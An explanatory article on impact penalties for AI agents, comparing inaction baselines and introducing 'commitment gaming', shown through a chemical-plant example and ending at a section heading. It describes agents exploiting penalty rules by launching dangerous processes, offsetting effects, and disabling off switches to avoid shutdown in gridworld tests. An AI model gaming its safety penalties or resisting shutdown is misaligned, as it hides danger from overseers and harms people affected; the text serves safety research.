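# Commitment gaming and delayed catastrophe when an AI agent is judged against stopping now

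## Measuring an agent's harm against doing nothing

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings more than its task requires. Many designers calculate the penalty by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Some rules compare the harm from each action with the harm from pausing at that moment. In commitment gaming, the agent defeats such a rule by first starting a process that ends in disaster unless someone keeps tending it. From then on, pausing would be so harmful that nearly every other action looks harmless by comparison. The agent need not intend this, and a designer who looks only at the penalties will find nothing wrong.

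Researchers developed impact penalties because rewards are hard to specify completely. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind gave the standard toy example on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. An agent whose goal is to cross a room breaks a vase on the shortest path, although it could have walked round it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about how the agent should treat everything else. Designers tend to get the second part wrong because it would have to list everything that should stay as it is. An impact penalty is a coarse substitute for that list, penalising large changes of any kind.

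### The parts of the penalty

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour brings the most reward. At each time step, the world is in some state, a full description of where everything is. The agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

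*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes that one of the agent's available actions is a noop, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. A noop is easy to provide in a toy world, but Krakovna acknowledged to AXRP that "doing nothing" is not so well defined in the real world, and that this is an obstacle to using such penalties in realistic settings.

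With a noop in hand, the agent's total reward at each step is

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state after the action, and s′ is the baseline, the imagined state that s is compared with. The deviation measure d measures how far s is from s′, and the weight β sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

The penalty's weight also has to be set so that it deters unintended effects but allows intended ones. Walking through the vase saves the agent a little time, and a moderate penalty outweighs that benefit. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which is just as irreversible, but the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty. A ban on irreversible change would rule out the omelette however large its reward, which is why Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint.

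### Three baselines

Suppose a robot starts wiping a kitchen table at 9:00. There is a sandwich on the table, and its owner eats it at 9:05. The robot also moves a cup to the sink while it works. At 9:10 it wipes one more stripe, and the designer wants to know how much change to penalize it for.

Under the starting-state baseline, the kitchen is compared with how it was at nine, when the sandwich was whole. The robot is penalized because the sandwich was eaten, even though it played no part in that, so it has a reason to take the sandwich away before anyone eats it. Researchers call this interference, which means preventing changes that the agent would not have caused in order to avoid being penalized for them.

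The initial inaction baseline compares the kitchen at ten past nine with how it would have been at that time if the robot had stood idle since nine. The sandwich would be gone either way, so the robot gets no penalty for it. The baseline penalizes the robot for the cup and the clean table at every step for as long as they differ from the idle version. An older form of this baseline, by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, uses a world in which nobody ever switched the system on. Lindner and colleagues point out that this world is slightly different, because an idle robot can still affect a kitchen by being in it.

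The stepwise inaction baseline compares the actual kitchen at ten past nine with the same kitchen if the robot had done all its earlier work but not the last stripe, so the penalty covers only that stripe.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise version, and their reasons are worth following because they are good ones. They rejected the starting state because it charges the agent for the moving hands of a clock. The initial inaction baseline avoids that, but it produces another odd incentive. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing items that someone has thrown out by mistake. It rescues a vase and collects the reward. In the imagined world without the robot the vase is gone, so the rescued vase now counts as a deviation at every step, and the cheapest course is to throw it away again. This is offsetting, the undoing of one's own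 earlier effect in order to get back to the baseline. (Sometimes it is exactly what one wants, as when an agent shuts a door that it opened.)

If the comparison restarts from the previous state, the baseline includes the rescued vase once the rescue is over. The agent is penalized for each action once, in the same step as any reward for that action, and a noop always has zero penalty. Turner and colleagues also wanted to allow for people responding to what the agent does. A baseline that restarts at every step includes those responses without penalizing the agent for them. The basic one-step comparison misses effects that appear only later, as both groups noted when they proposed it.

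Names vary in the literature. *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field by Naiff and Goel (2023), uses the term "future inaction baseline" for the case in which the agent does nothing from the present state onwards. This baseline branches off at the same point as the stepwise baseline but includes later consequences.

### From a difference to a charge

A baseline only says what to compare with. A designer still has to decide which differences matter and whether improvements count. Krakovna and colleagues write a broad family of deviation measures as

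$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

where each V is some source of value, w is its weight, and f decides how to treat the gap between baseline and reality. Suppose one such value would have been 10 after a noop. If the action brings it down to 7, every sensible f gives a charge of 3. If the action raises it to 12, the choices part ways. A signed difference gives −2, a refund. A truncated difference, max(d, 0), gives 0: worsening costs something and improvement is free. An absolute difference, |d|, gives 2, so the agent pays for the improvement as well.

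Two measures dominate the early literature. One is relative reachability, the average loss, over all states of the environment, in how easily the agent can reach each state. Its original form uses the truncated difference, which counts losses in reachability but not gains. It therefore penalizes breaking a vase, because the agent can no longer reach any state with the vase intact, but does not penalize gaining new options.

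Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of other reward functions, which may be random, and measures how well the agent could still do on each. Turner and colleagues take the absolute difference, so they penalize a gain in ability as much as a loss.

Turner and colleagues defend penalizing improvements as well as losses with the case of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down. Staying switched on improves the agent's prospects on almost any goal, so an absolute penalty discourages it from avoiding shutdown, while a truncated penalty, which counts only losses, does not. Krakovna's group found some support for this in a small test world with an off switch, though they had results only for the starting-state and initial inaction baselines. Under the initial inaction baseline, agents with truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch,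 and agents with absolute versions left it alone. However, an absolute penalty also discourages changes people would welcome.

### The conveyor-belt experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves square by square. The results are early, from 2018 and 2019, and come from simple learning agents that stored a value for every state and action in a table.

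In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt moves a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry human eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt, so only the penalty gives it a reason to remove the sushi. In the Vase environment, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt. Each episode lasts 20 steps, and the test is whether the agent then leaves the vase alone or puts it back.

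Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000. The researchers scored behaviour with a performance function that the agent could not observe. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, and averaged them over 20 random seeds.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 for relative reachability and attainable utility: the agent takes the sushi off the belt | Good for all measures |
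| Initial inaction | Near 1 for all measures | 0 for discounted relative reachability: the agent puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | Near 1 for all measures | Good for all measures |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase, so the penalties caused the zeros. A badly chosen weight doesn't explain them either, because for every penalty the researchers tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best hidden score. This procedure also makes the good results look better than they would in practice, where a designer has no hidden score to tune against.

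Whether the agent offsets depends on details of the deviation measure. With discounting, a state that takes longer to reach counts as less reachable, and a broken vase is slightly harder to reach once the vase is safely off the belt. That small penalty, repeated at every step, was enough to make the agent put the vase back on the belt. Without discounting and with truncation, taking the vase off incurs no penalty because the agent can reverse it, so there was nothing to offset. The agent offset under every absolute version of the measure. With discounted attainable utility and truncation, it avoided offsetting some of the time, which the researchers attributed to the learning not having converged.

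In the Sushi world, a cruder measure, which records only how hard it is to return to the baseline state, passed the test even with the starting-state baseline. The agent could never restore the starting state, so the penalty stayed at its maximum and gave the agent no reason to prefer one route over another. In an interview with AXRP, Krakovna called this an artefact of the gridworld. She had also had to patch the Vase world, because in its first version the agent repeatedly put the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward. By the time of the interview, she had grown less keen on the Vase test and had turned back towards the initial inaction baseline.

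Still, two teams found the main pattern using separate code. Turner and colleagues ran their own comparison in five gridworlds, mostly with agents that planned nine steps ahead. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, an Alignment Forum summary of both projects, reports that the two sets of results were similar except for the starting-state baseline in the off-switch world. Neither team could show how any of this scales. Computing relative reachability exactly requires the reachability between every pair of states, which is infeasible in anything much larger than a gridworld.

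### Harm compared with a default action

Philosophers and statisticians have a comparison of the same shape for harm to a person. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula with a default action in place of "not performed". In outline, the harm of an action is

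$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}}\}\big]$$

where U is how well off the person is, and the average runs over what would have happened under the default, given what did happen. An agent that avoids harm then maximises U − λh. This is the penalty formula again, with a truncated difference and with λ as the weight.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, compared with 50% without treatment, so comparing average survival does not distinguish them. Treatment 1 kills nobody who would have lived without it, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

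So it matters whether one truncates before or after averaging. Truncating the difference between the averages gives zero harm for both treatments, since both beat no treatment overall. Truncating each patient's difference before averaging counts the deaths as harm. A signed difference doesn't help, because Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm equals the ordinary difference in expected utility. In a single decision with a fixed default, a signed penalty on the same utility would leave the ranking of actions unchanged.

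Harm truncated patient by patient cannot be calculated from survival rates alone. Survival rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with it are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2, depending on how many of the patients who die under treatment would otherwise have lived. No trial can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so calculating the harm requires a causal model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) restates the definition as a "counterfactual harm gap" between a decision and a default decision. It reaches a similar limit: an observer who sees only what an AI system does can determine the system's own estimate of the harm only to within a range.

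The default need not be inaction. In one case that Richens and colleagues discuss, a bystander with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated and the patient dies. The natural default is no treatment, so the harm is zero. In another, clinical guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, and the doctor gives nothing. The default is now treatment 1, so the same omission has positive expected harm. The formula does not determine the right default, so whoever poses the question has to choose it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead uses a default level of utility, which also has to be chosen, and counts an outcome as harm only if it falls below that level.

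Recent work on this kind of comparison has found more problems with it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate, the share of individuals who do worse under one action than they would have done under another, and notes that this rate can be large even for the action that is better on average. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct three tuberculosis treatments for which pairwise harm is circular: B is less harmful than A, C is less harmful than B, and C is more harmful than A. They conclude that treatments should be ranked by expected utility instead of counterfactual comparison. A less drastic response is to compare all three treatments with the same default. This gives each treatment a single number and so removes the circle, but the ranking may depend on the default.

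*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats an agent's actions somewhat as an insurer treats risks. It defines a side effect as a change to designated outside systems, such as ledgers or security permissions, relative to a null action, that the agent cannot quickly and cheaply reverse alone. For pricing, it instead compares the action with a "safe default", the least committing action that still serves the same intent. The contract fixes that default in advance, so an operator cannot wait to see the charge and then pick the default that makes it smallest. But fixing the default does not by itself stop an agent from changing the state of the world in which the default would run.

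### Why a proof needs the comparison first

The choice of baseline also matters when trying to prove that a system is safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety guaranteed by design among its research directions, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes the usual scheme. A world model predicts what an action would lead to, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks the predictions against the specification. The proof holds relative to the specification, so "the system causes no harm" has to be made precise before anyone can prove it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls harm a vague predicate and allows that its definition may have to refer to counterfactual variables, meaning what would have happened otherwise.

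On a comparative definition, an agent does harm if it leaves the world worse than it would otherwise have been, and the baseline specifies what "otherwise" means. Even if a system is proven never to take an action that leaves the world worse than a noop in its place would, it can still leave the world worse than if nobody had ever deployed it. Some verification work deliberately leaves the choice of baseline open. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives upper bounds on the probability of a harm event H, and requires only that H either happens or does not. Anyone who defines H comparatively has to choose a baseline, and the bound will be no better than that choice.

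## How a process that must be tended hides its danger

An agent runs a small chemical plant that starts idle. From idle, the agent can "launch" a reaction. While the reaction runs, "tend" keeps it running for one more step, and "wind down" returns the plant to idle in one step. If the agent takes a noop instead, the plant explodes, causing lasting harm of 100. Careless tending keeps the reaction running but leaks chemicals, causing lasting harm of 10. The whole run earns a reward of 50, and an idle plant earns nothing.

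The stepwise inaction baseline, in its plain one-step form, compares the plant just after an action with the plant just after a noop. Let H(s) be the lasting harm that has already happened in state s, and let N(s) be the state that one noop leads to. Each action then gives the difference

$$H(s_{t+1}) - H(N(s_t))$$

The table gives the truncated and the absolute penalty for each action. To keep the sums easy, the weight β is 1 and there is no discounting.

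| State and action | Harm after the action | Harm after a noop | Truncated penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle: launch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running: tend | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Running: tend with a leak | 10 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Running: wind down | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Running: noop | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Every truncated penalty is zero, so an agent that launches the reaction and then does nothing causes harm of 100 without incurring a penalty at either step. The launch is not penalized because nothing has gone wrong yet, and the noop has a penalty of zero by definition.

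In ordinary operation the explosion never happens. To earn the reward of 50, the agent tends the reaction and then winds it down. Its log shows a finished job with no harm and no penalties, just like the log of a job that was never dangerous. The danger would become visible only if something stopped the agent halfway.

Two faults combine here. The agent incurs no penalty for the launch because the harm comes later, and none for the leak because stopping would be worse. Either fault can occur alone, so fixing one may leave the other.

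### Harm that comes after the comparison

The rule compares launching with doing nothing one step after the launch, when the reaction is running and nobody is hurt. At the next step, the rule takes a plant with a running reaction as its new starting point. From then on, the explosion is what happens if the agent does nothing, so it is part of the baseline and does not count as an effect of the launch.

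*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler case, in which an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is in the air and whole. It would also be whole if the agent had held on, so a comparison of damage finds no difference. From then on, the vase falls and breaks in the baseline too, so the rule never penalizes the agent for breaking it.

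The result depends partly on what the deviation measure counts. Relative reachability counts lost options instead of damage. If the agent cannot catch the falling vase, every state with the vase back on its shelf becomes unreachable as soon as the agent lets go, and an accurate reachability measure penalizes that immediately. But it would not penalize the agent for putting a vase on a conveyor belt that ends in a drop, the example Krakovna and colleagues used when they first discussed delayed effects. The agent can still lift the vase off, so it has not lost any options yet.

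As with the vase on the belt, relative reachability without discounting gives launching the reaction a penalty of zero. Before the launch, the agent could reach an idle plant, a running one or an exploded one. It can still reach all three afterwards, because winding down takes a single step. A better deviation measure may not solve this problem. An agent that can tend a process can usually also end it, so the launch may not remove any options for the agent.

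The standard fix is to add inaction rollouts, which simulate what happens if the agent stops after the launch, so that the comparison includes the explosion.

### Why a leak costs nothing

Once the reaction is running, the rule compares every action with an explosion. A leak of 10 is 90 better than that, so its truncated penalty is zero. In general, if a noop would cause harm D, an action that causes harm h costs

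$$\max(0,\; h - D)$$

If D, the harm from the disaster that the agent is holding off, is 100, then a leak of 99 brings no penalty and a leak of 150 brings a penalty of only 50. The agent is penalized only for harm beyond what that disaster would cause.

The allowance also renews at every step. Suppose the agent leaks at each of twenty steps. By the last one it has caused harm of 200, twice as much as the explosion would have done at the start. But the final comparison is between a total of 200 if the agent leaks again and 290 if it takes a noop, and both totals include the 190 from the nineteen earlier leaks. The penalty is still zero, and it would stay zero however many times the agent leaked, because nothing in the rule adds up the leaks.

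The rule makes the same allowance for an agent that has done nothing wrong. In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road, where a noop at any moment would make the car leave the road and crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the rule doesn't penalize the spill, because a crash would be worse. The agent didn't create this danger, which was part of the task, and the danger isn't hidden, since everyone knows that a moving car needs a driver. The baseline is still useless for judging how carefully the agent drives.

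So the coffee example shows what happens when stopping is disastrous, even if nobody overlooked a delayed effect. The dropped vase shows that a delayed effect can go unpenalized even when the agent has nothing to tend afterwards. The difference matters for repairs. A rule that penalized the launch by the full 100 would give the agent a good reason not to start the reaction, but if the agent started it anyway, or had to start it for the task, every leak of up to 100 would still go unpenalized for the rest of the run.

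Lindner and colleagues see this as a limit on where such baselines can be used. Taking no action is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but it can be disastrous in tasks that need continuous control, such as driving a car on a highway. They consider the problem particularly serious for the stepwise baseline, which assumes inaction from the previous state. At every step of the journey, that baseline leaves a car at full speed without a driver, whereas inaction from the start would leave the car parked if it began the day that way.

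### The absolute penalty makes the explosion cheapest

An absolute difference does respond to the running reaction, but it penalizes the actions that prevent the explosion. The launch still has a penalty of 0. Once the reaction is running, tending it and winding it down each have a penalty of 100, because each leaves the plant 100 better off than the noop would, while the noop lets the plant explode and has no penalty.

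The rule gives the agent a penalty of 100 for tending the plant cleanly and 90 for tending it with a leak, so the agent reduces its penalty by 10 if it lets the leak poison the ground. The penalty measures distance from the baseline, in which the plant explodes, and a leaking plant is slightly more like an exploded plant than a clean one is.

The penalty for a single clean step of tending is twice the reward for the whole run, so once the reaction is running, an agent that maximises reward minus penalty lets it explode. Whether such an agent would launch the reaction at all depends on when the reward arrives. If all 50 comes on completion, launching the reaction and letting it explode scores 0, the same as staying idle, so the agent has no preference. If even a small part of the reward comes with the launch, launching the reaction and letting it explode is the best plan.

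Lowering the weight β does not remove the incentive to let the process explode. At β = 0.1, each step of tending carries a penalty of 10, which the reward from a short run can outweigh. But once the agent has collected all its reward and has only to wind the process down, doing so brings no reward and a penalty of 100β, while a noop carries no penalty. The noop therefore scores higher for any β above zero, even though it leads to the explosion.

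The shutdown case that Turner and colleagues used to defend the absolute difference depends on the same mechanism. The penalty discourages the agent from changing what would happen if it did nothing, so the agent accepts a shutdown or an explosion that would follow from its inaction. The same penalty applies to steering on the winding road.

A signed difference fails in another way, because it gives the agent a reward of 100 for each clean step of tending and another 100 for winding the reaction down. An agent with no task would therefore gain by launching reactions in order to tend them.

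### Dangers the agent inherited

Suppose someone else has already started the reaction at a second plant when the owner brings in the agent to tend it and wind it down safely. The owner would not want to penalize the agent for tending the reaction or preventing an explosion, so the truncated zeros are mostly right for this plant, except the one for the leak, which should be penalized.

The rule calculates a penalty from the previous state and the latest action, and this plant is in the same state as the first one, with a running reaction that explodes if left alone. The two agents' penalties are therefore identical from that point on, even though one agent created the danger and the other took a job looking after it.

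Recording in the state who launched the reaction would not help by itself, because the baseline copies the previous state, including that record, and changes only the last action. The record is then the same on both sides of the comparison and drops out of the difference. To use it, the designer would have to write a separate rule about who is responsible for what, which the baseline was supposed to make unnecessary.

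Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for, and the two plants show why this matters. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that the baseline should represent what happens by default, which need not be safe. If the default turns out badly, the agent did not cause the outcome, so it does not count as a side effect. Lindner and colleagues hold that the baseline should represent a safe policy, under which the system harms neither its environment nor itself.

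These views lead to different conclusions about the inherited reaction. If the baseline is a default, the agent did not cause an explosion that follows its inaction, and the explosion does not count against it. If the baseline has to be safe, inaction is not a suitable baseline for that plant, and the designer needs another one, such as a procedure for winding the reaction down.

Both views reject the one-step noop for the reaction that the agent launched. The noop is not safe, and it is not a default that the agent had no part in, since the agent started the reaction. The 2020 argument works for the initial inaction baseline, which is the one the paper recommends. In the stepwise version, the supposed default includes everything the agent has done up to its last action, so the premise that the agent did not cause the outcome is false.

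Even the initial inaction baseline depends on when the agent's record starts. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. The car is already at speed when the record starts, so this baseline contains a crash too.

### A valid proof of the wrong property

Suppose a developer wants to certify the agent for the first plant and writes the specification "no action leaves the plant worse than stopping would". In symbols, at every step

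$$H(s_{t+1}) \le H(N(s_t))$$

The proof takes one line per action. A launch gives 0 ≤ 0, tending gives 0 ≤ 100, a leak gives 10 ≤ 100, winding down gives 0 ≤ 100, and a noop gives equality in any state. So the property holds for every action in every state. The proof would remain valid with a perfect model of the plant and a flawless verifier.

It also holds for every agent that anyone could put in the plant, including one that launches the reaction and leaves it, and one that leaks at every step for a year, so as a specification it rules nothing out. A reviewer can check for this quickly by taking the worst behaviour available in the model and seeing whether the certificate would cover it.

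People who read the certificate will probably take it to mean that the plant ends up no worse than if the agent had done nothing from the start. After two steps, that would be

$$H(s_2) \le H(N(N(s_0)))$$

The one-step property guarantees that s₁ is no worse than N(s₀), and that s₂ is no worse than N(s₁). To conclude that s₂ is no worse than N(N(s₀)), we also need N(s₁) to be no worse than N(N(s₀)). This requires assuming that if one state is no worse than another, it is still no worse after a noop in both. With that assumption, the same argument extends the guarantee to a run of any length.

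The launch breaks the assumption. A running plant and an idle plant both have harm of 0, but after one noop the running plant has harm of 100 and the idle one still has 0. The proof fails as a guarantee about the whole run only here, because H records only harm that has already happened.

The assumption is true in some settings, such as a kitchen where nothing gets worse while the robot stands still. There, a noop leaves H unchanged, so it preserves any ordering by harm, and a one-step proof supports the longer claim. A developer who relies on such a proof should therefore have to show that the agent cannot start anything that gets worse when the agent stops. Constraints on safe stopping make that condition a separate rule.

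### Juggling bombs

Krakovna raised the problem of delayed effects in 2018, before *Conservative Agency* appeared. Turner was then working on whitelisting, in which a designer lists the changes an agent may make to objects and penalizes it for any others. He wanted to combine the list with a stepwise comparison, so that the agent would not be penalized for what people chose to do in response. Krakovna first worried about manipulation, because an agent that isn't penalized for people's reactions can cause harm by provoking them. She later objected more generally that the comparison misses delayed effects of every kind.

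She used the example of the vase on the conveyor belt to show why a list of permitted changes would not help. Moving a vase onto a belt is harmful if the vase falls off the end, but routine in a vase factory, where the belt takes it to the next stage of manufacture. To handle both cases, the list would need accurate causal knowledge about each workplace. Turner replied that his formula was meant to follow the effects of each action indefinitely, and he agreed that this was a lot to expect from a model.

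Later that year Turner listed requirements for impact measures. One, which he called "shutdown-safe", is that a measure should penalize any plan that would have a large impact if somebody disabled the agent partway through. He gave two reasons. People may want to switch the agent off, which is hard if its plans are harmless only when completed. Such plans are also fragile, since a single failed step can cause the harm. He compared this to juggling bombs, which it would be odd to call low-impact even if the juggler is good enough not to drop any.

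Turner's earlier work on whitelisting leaned toward the opposite view, that an agent causes no side effect when it pushes a vase off a table and catches it, provided it was sure of making the catch. The shutdown-safe requirement would penalize the push, because it judges a plan by how it would end if interrupted rather than if completed. How much this difference matters depends on how likely an interruption is. Suppose a fault or an operator has a 1% chance of halting the plant's agent at each step. Over fifty steps of tending, the chance of an explosion is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The expected harm is then about 40, which offsets most of the reward of 50, but the one-step penalty for the launch is still zero.

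In 2020 Turner said he no longer endorsed grading impact measures against that list, but the bomb juggler is still a good test case for a proposed rule, even if one rejects the other requirements.

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it partly because doing nothing incurs no penalty, and aims to penalize only actions with negative effects. Both choices are reasonable where doing nothing is safe, but in the chemical plant they produce the column of zeros.

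The evidence for all this comes from thought experiments (the vase, the coffee, the bombs and the chemical plant), not from actual experiments. The conveyor-belt gridworlds could not have fully exposed the problem, because none of them contains a process the agent has to keep tending. The stepwise baseline's good scores in those tests are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with a plant or a car.

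### Accidental and optimised cases

The agent in the first plant launches the reaction because the run is worth 50. It would do the same with no penalty at all, so it isn't exploiting the rule. The rule failed to deter a dangerous plan, but it didn't create the incentive for one. Most cases a designer meets will probably be accidental in this way, since plenty of useful work involves things that need tending.

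A small change gives the agent a reason to launch that comes from the penalty itself. Set the reward for the run aside and suppose that there is a repair job worth 20, which always leaks 10. The agent can do the job in an idle plant or while it tends a reaction. Under the truncated rule, the two plans score as follows:

- In the idle plant, a noop would do no harm, so the leak costs 10 and the job brings in 20 − 10 = 10.
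- With a reaction running, the launch costs 0, the leak costs 0 and winding down costs 0, so the job brings in the full 20.

The agent launches a reaction that nobody needs, because the threat of an explosion means the leak incurs no penalty. If the score included no penalty at all, both plans would score 20 and the agent would gain nothing by launching. This is commitment gaming driven by optimisation. A learning agent that tries both plans often enough will find that launching scores higher.

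The two cases call for different responses, and a designer can often tell them apart by running the agent again with β set to zero. If the agent still launches the reaction, the task is the cause, and the designer must decide whether the task is worth the danger. If it stops launching, the penalty was the cause, and raising β will make things worse. At β = 3, the repair done without a reaction would lose 10 overall, while the repair done with one would still earn 20.

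In her exchange with Turner, Krakovna had already warned that an agent would have an incentive to channel its impact through permitted changes whose later consequences are hard to model. The plant example shows that the scale of the process also matters. A running process exempts harm from the penalty only up to the amount of harm that stopping it would cause. If an agent's job does harm of 500 and stopping the reaction would do harm of 100, the agent is still penalised for the remaining 400. To avoid the penalty entirely, it needs a process that would do harm of at least 500 if abandoned, and the rule does not penalise starting that process either.

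## Simulating a future in which the agent stops

The launch at the chemical plant cost nothing because the rule compared the two plants one step later, when both were still whole. Inaction rollouts let the comparison run on. Each one simulates what follows if the agent takes only noops from a given state on, and the rule needs two of them for every action:

1. Take the action, then simulate noops.
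2. From the same starting state, take a noop in place of the action, then simulate noops.
3. Compare the two simulated futures and penalize the agent for the difference.

The two futures differ in only one action, so that action causes any other difference between them, even one that appears late. Krakovna and colleagues explain this with the vase on the conveyor belt. Suppose the agent puts the vase on the belt. In the first future the vase reaches the end two steps later and breaks, and in the second it stays where it was. The agent is therefore penalized for the breakage in the step in which it puts the vase on the belt, when it can still choose not to.

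Naiff and Goel observe that a rollout of fixed length amounts to a short initial inaction baseline that starts afresh at every step.

### Two formulas for the comparison

Let N(s) again be the state that one noop leads to, and let Nᵏ(s) be the state after k noops in a row. The actual state after the action is s, and s′ is the state after a noop in its place. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at one later step:

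$$\sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(N^k(s')) - V_x(N^k(s))\big)$$

The sources of value V, the weights w and the function f are the same as in the general deviation measure. The designer fixes k in advance, and k = 0 gives the one-step rule. This is simple to compute, but, as Krakovna and colleagues object, it ignores everything that happens after step k.

Their own version adds up all the later steps. It replaces each value V with a "rollout value":

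$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x(N^k(s))$$

The factor γᵏ gives later states less weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so a value that stays at 100 forever has a rollout value of 100. The penalty is the weighted sum of f(RV(s′) − RV(s)). Because f is applied after the sum over time, a gain at one simulated step can cancel a loss at another.

To avoid adding up an endless series, Krakovna and colleagues give a recursion, which calculates the rollout value of a state from that of the next one. They write I(s) for the state after a noop, and the paper prints

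$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\big(V_x(s) + \gamma\, RV_x(I(s))\big)$$

This does not match their own sum. If one splits off the first term of the sum, what remains is γ times the rollout value of the next state, and that value already contains its factor of 1 − γ. The printed version applies the factor a second time. The form that follows from the sum is

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V_x(s) + \gamma\, RV_x(N(s))$$

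The slip may be just a misplaced bracket, but it matters to anyone who copies the line into a program. At γ = 0.99, the printed recursion turns a constant value of 100 into a rollout value of about 1, and it discounts later steps so steeply that the penalty barely depends on them.

### The launch now costs 99

In the chemical plant, the only source of value is the absence of lasting harm, so V(s) = −H(s). β is still 1, and the discount factor is now 0.99 because the sum requires one.

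After a launch, the simulated plant is whole for one moment and then explodes at the first noop. An exploded plant stays exploded, so its rollout value is −100, and the recursion gives

$$RV(\text{running}) = 0.01 \times 0 + 0.99 \times (-100) = -99$$

If the agent takes a noop instead of launching, the plant stays idle and the rollout value is 0. The penalty for the launch is therefore 99. Turner and colleagues' version gives 100 for any k of 1 or more, since by then one plant has exploded and the other has not. (With the printed recursion the launch would cost about 0.01.)

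The whole run earns 50, so launching leaves the agent at −49 at best, while staying idle leaves it at 0. Later steps cannot make up the loss under a truncated or an absolute difference, because neither ever adds to the agent's reward, so the agent does not launch. This still depends on the weight β, since launching stops being worthwhile only once 99β exceeds 50, at a β of about 0.51. Under the one-step rule, no weight would have prevented the launch, because the penalty it multiplied was zero.

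The rollout also removes the agent's reason to launch a reaction as cover for the leaky repair job, because the agent would gain at most 10 from this trick and would now lose 99.

A rule with rollouts also passes the test of the juggled bombs, because the agent's skill at tending does not lower the penalty. The rule is strict, however. The agent with a 1% chance of halting at each step has an expected harm of about 40, but it now receives a penalty of 99, as if it were certain to halt.

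### Why a measure that already looks ahead needs rollouts

Attainable utility and reachability measure what the agent could still achieve, but they may miss a delayed effect without simulation. Turner and colleagues use an off-switch example to show why.

In the example, the agent shuts down permanently unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step that the agent is on. If the agent disables the switch at once, it can collect 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99.

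A noop at the first step looks almost as good. Attainable utility assumes that from the next step on the agent pursues the auxiliary reward as well as it can, and an agent that wanted only to stay on would disable the switch at the second step. Turner and colleagues put the value of the noop at γ/(1 − γ), or 99, so the penalty for disabling the switch is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 1$$

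It should even be 0 on a strict reading of their definitions, because the agent is still on during the step when it idles. Either way, the one-step rule compares disabling the switch now with disabling it a moment later.

With rollouts, the agent's attainable utility is measured only after it has gone on doing nothing. If the agent began by disabling the switch, it is still on by then and its attainable utility is 1/(1 − γ), whereas otherwise it has shut down and the value is 0. The penalty for disabling the switch rises from 1 to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here and 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that the team used in its experiments.

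Relative reachability has the same gap at the chemical plant, where its undiscounted form gave the launch a penalty of zero. In the rollout, the agent doesn't wind the reaction down, so the plant explodes and two of its three states, idle and running, become unreachable. At γ = 0.99, the reachability of each falls by 0.99 and that of the exploded state doesn't fall, so the average loss is 0.66.

### Testing rollouts in five gridworlds

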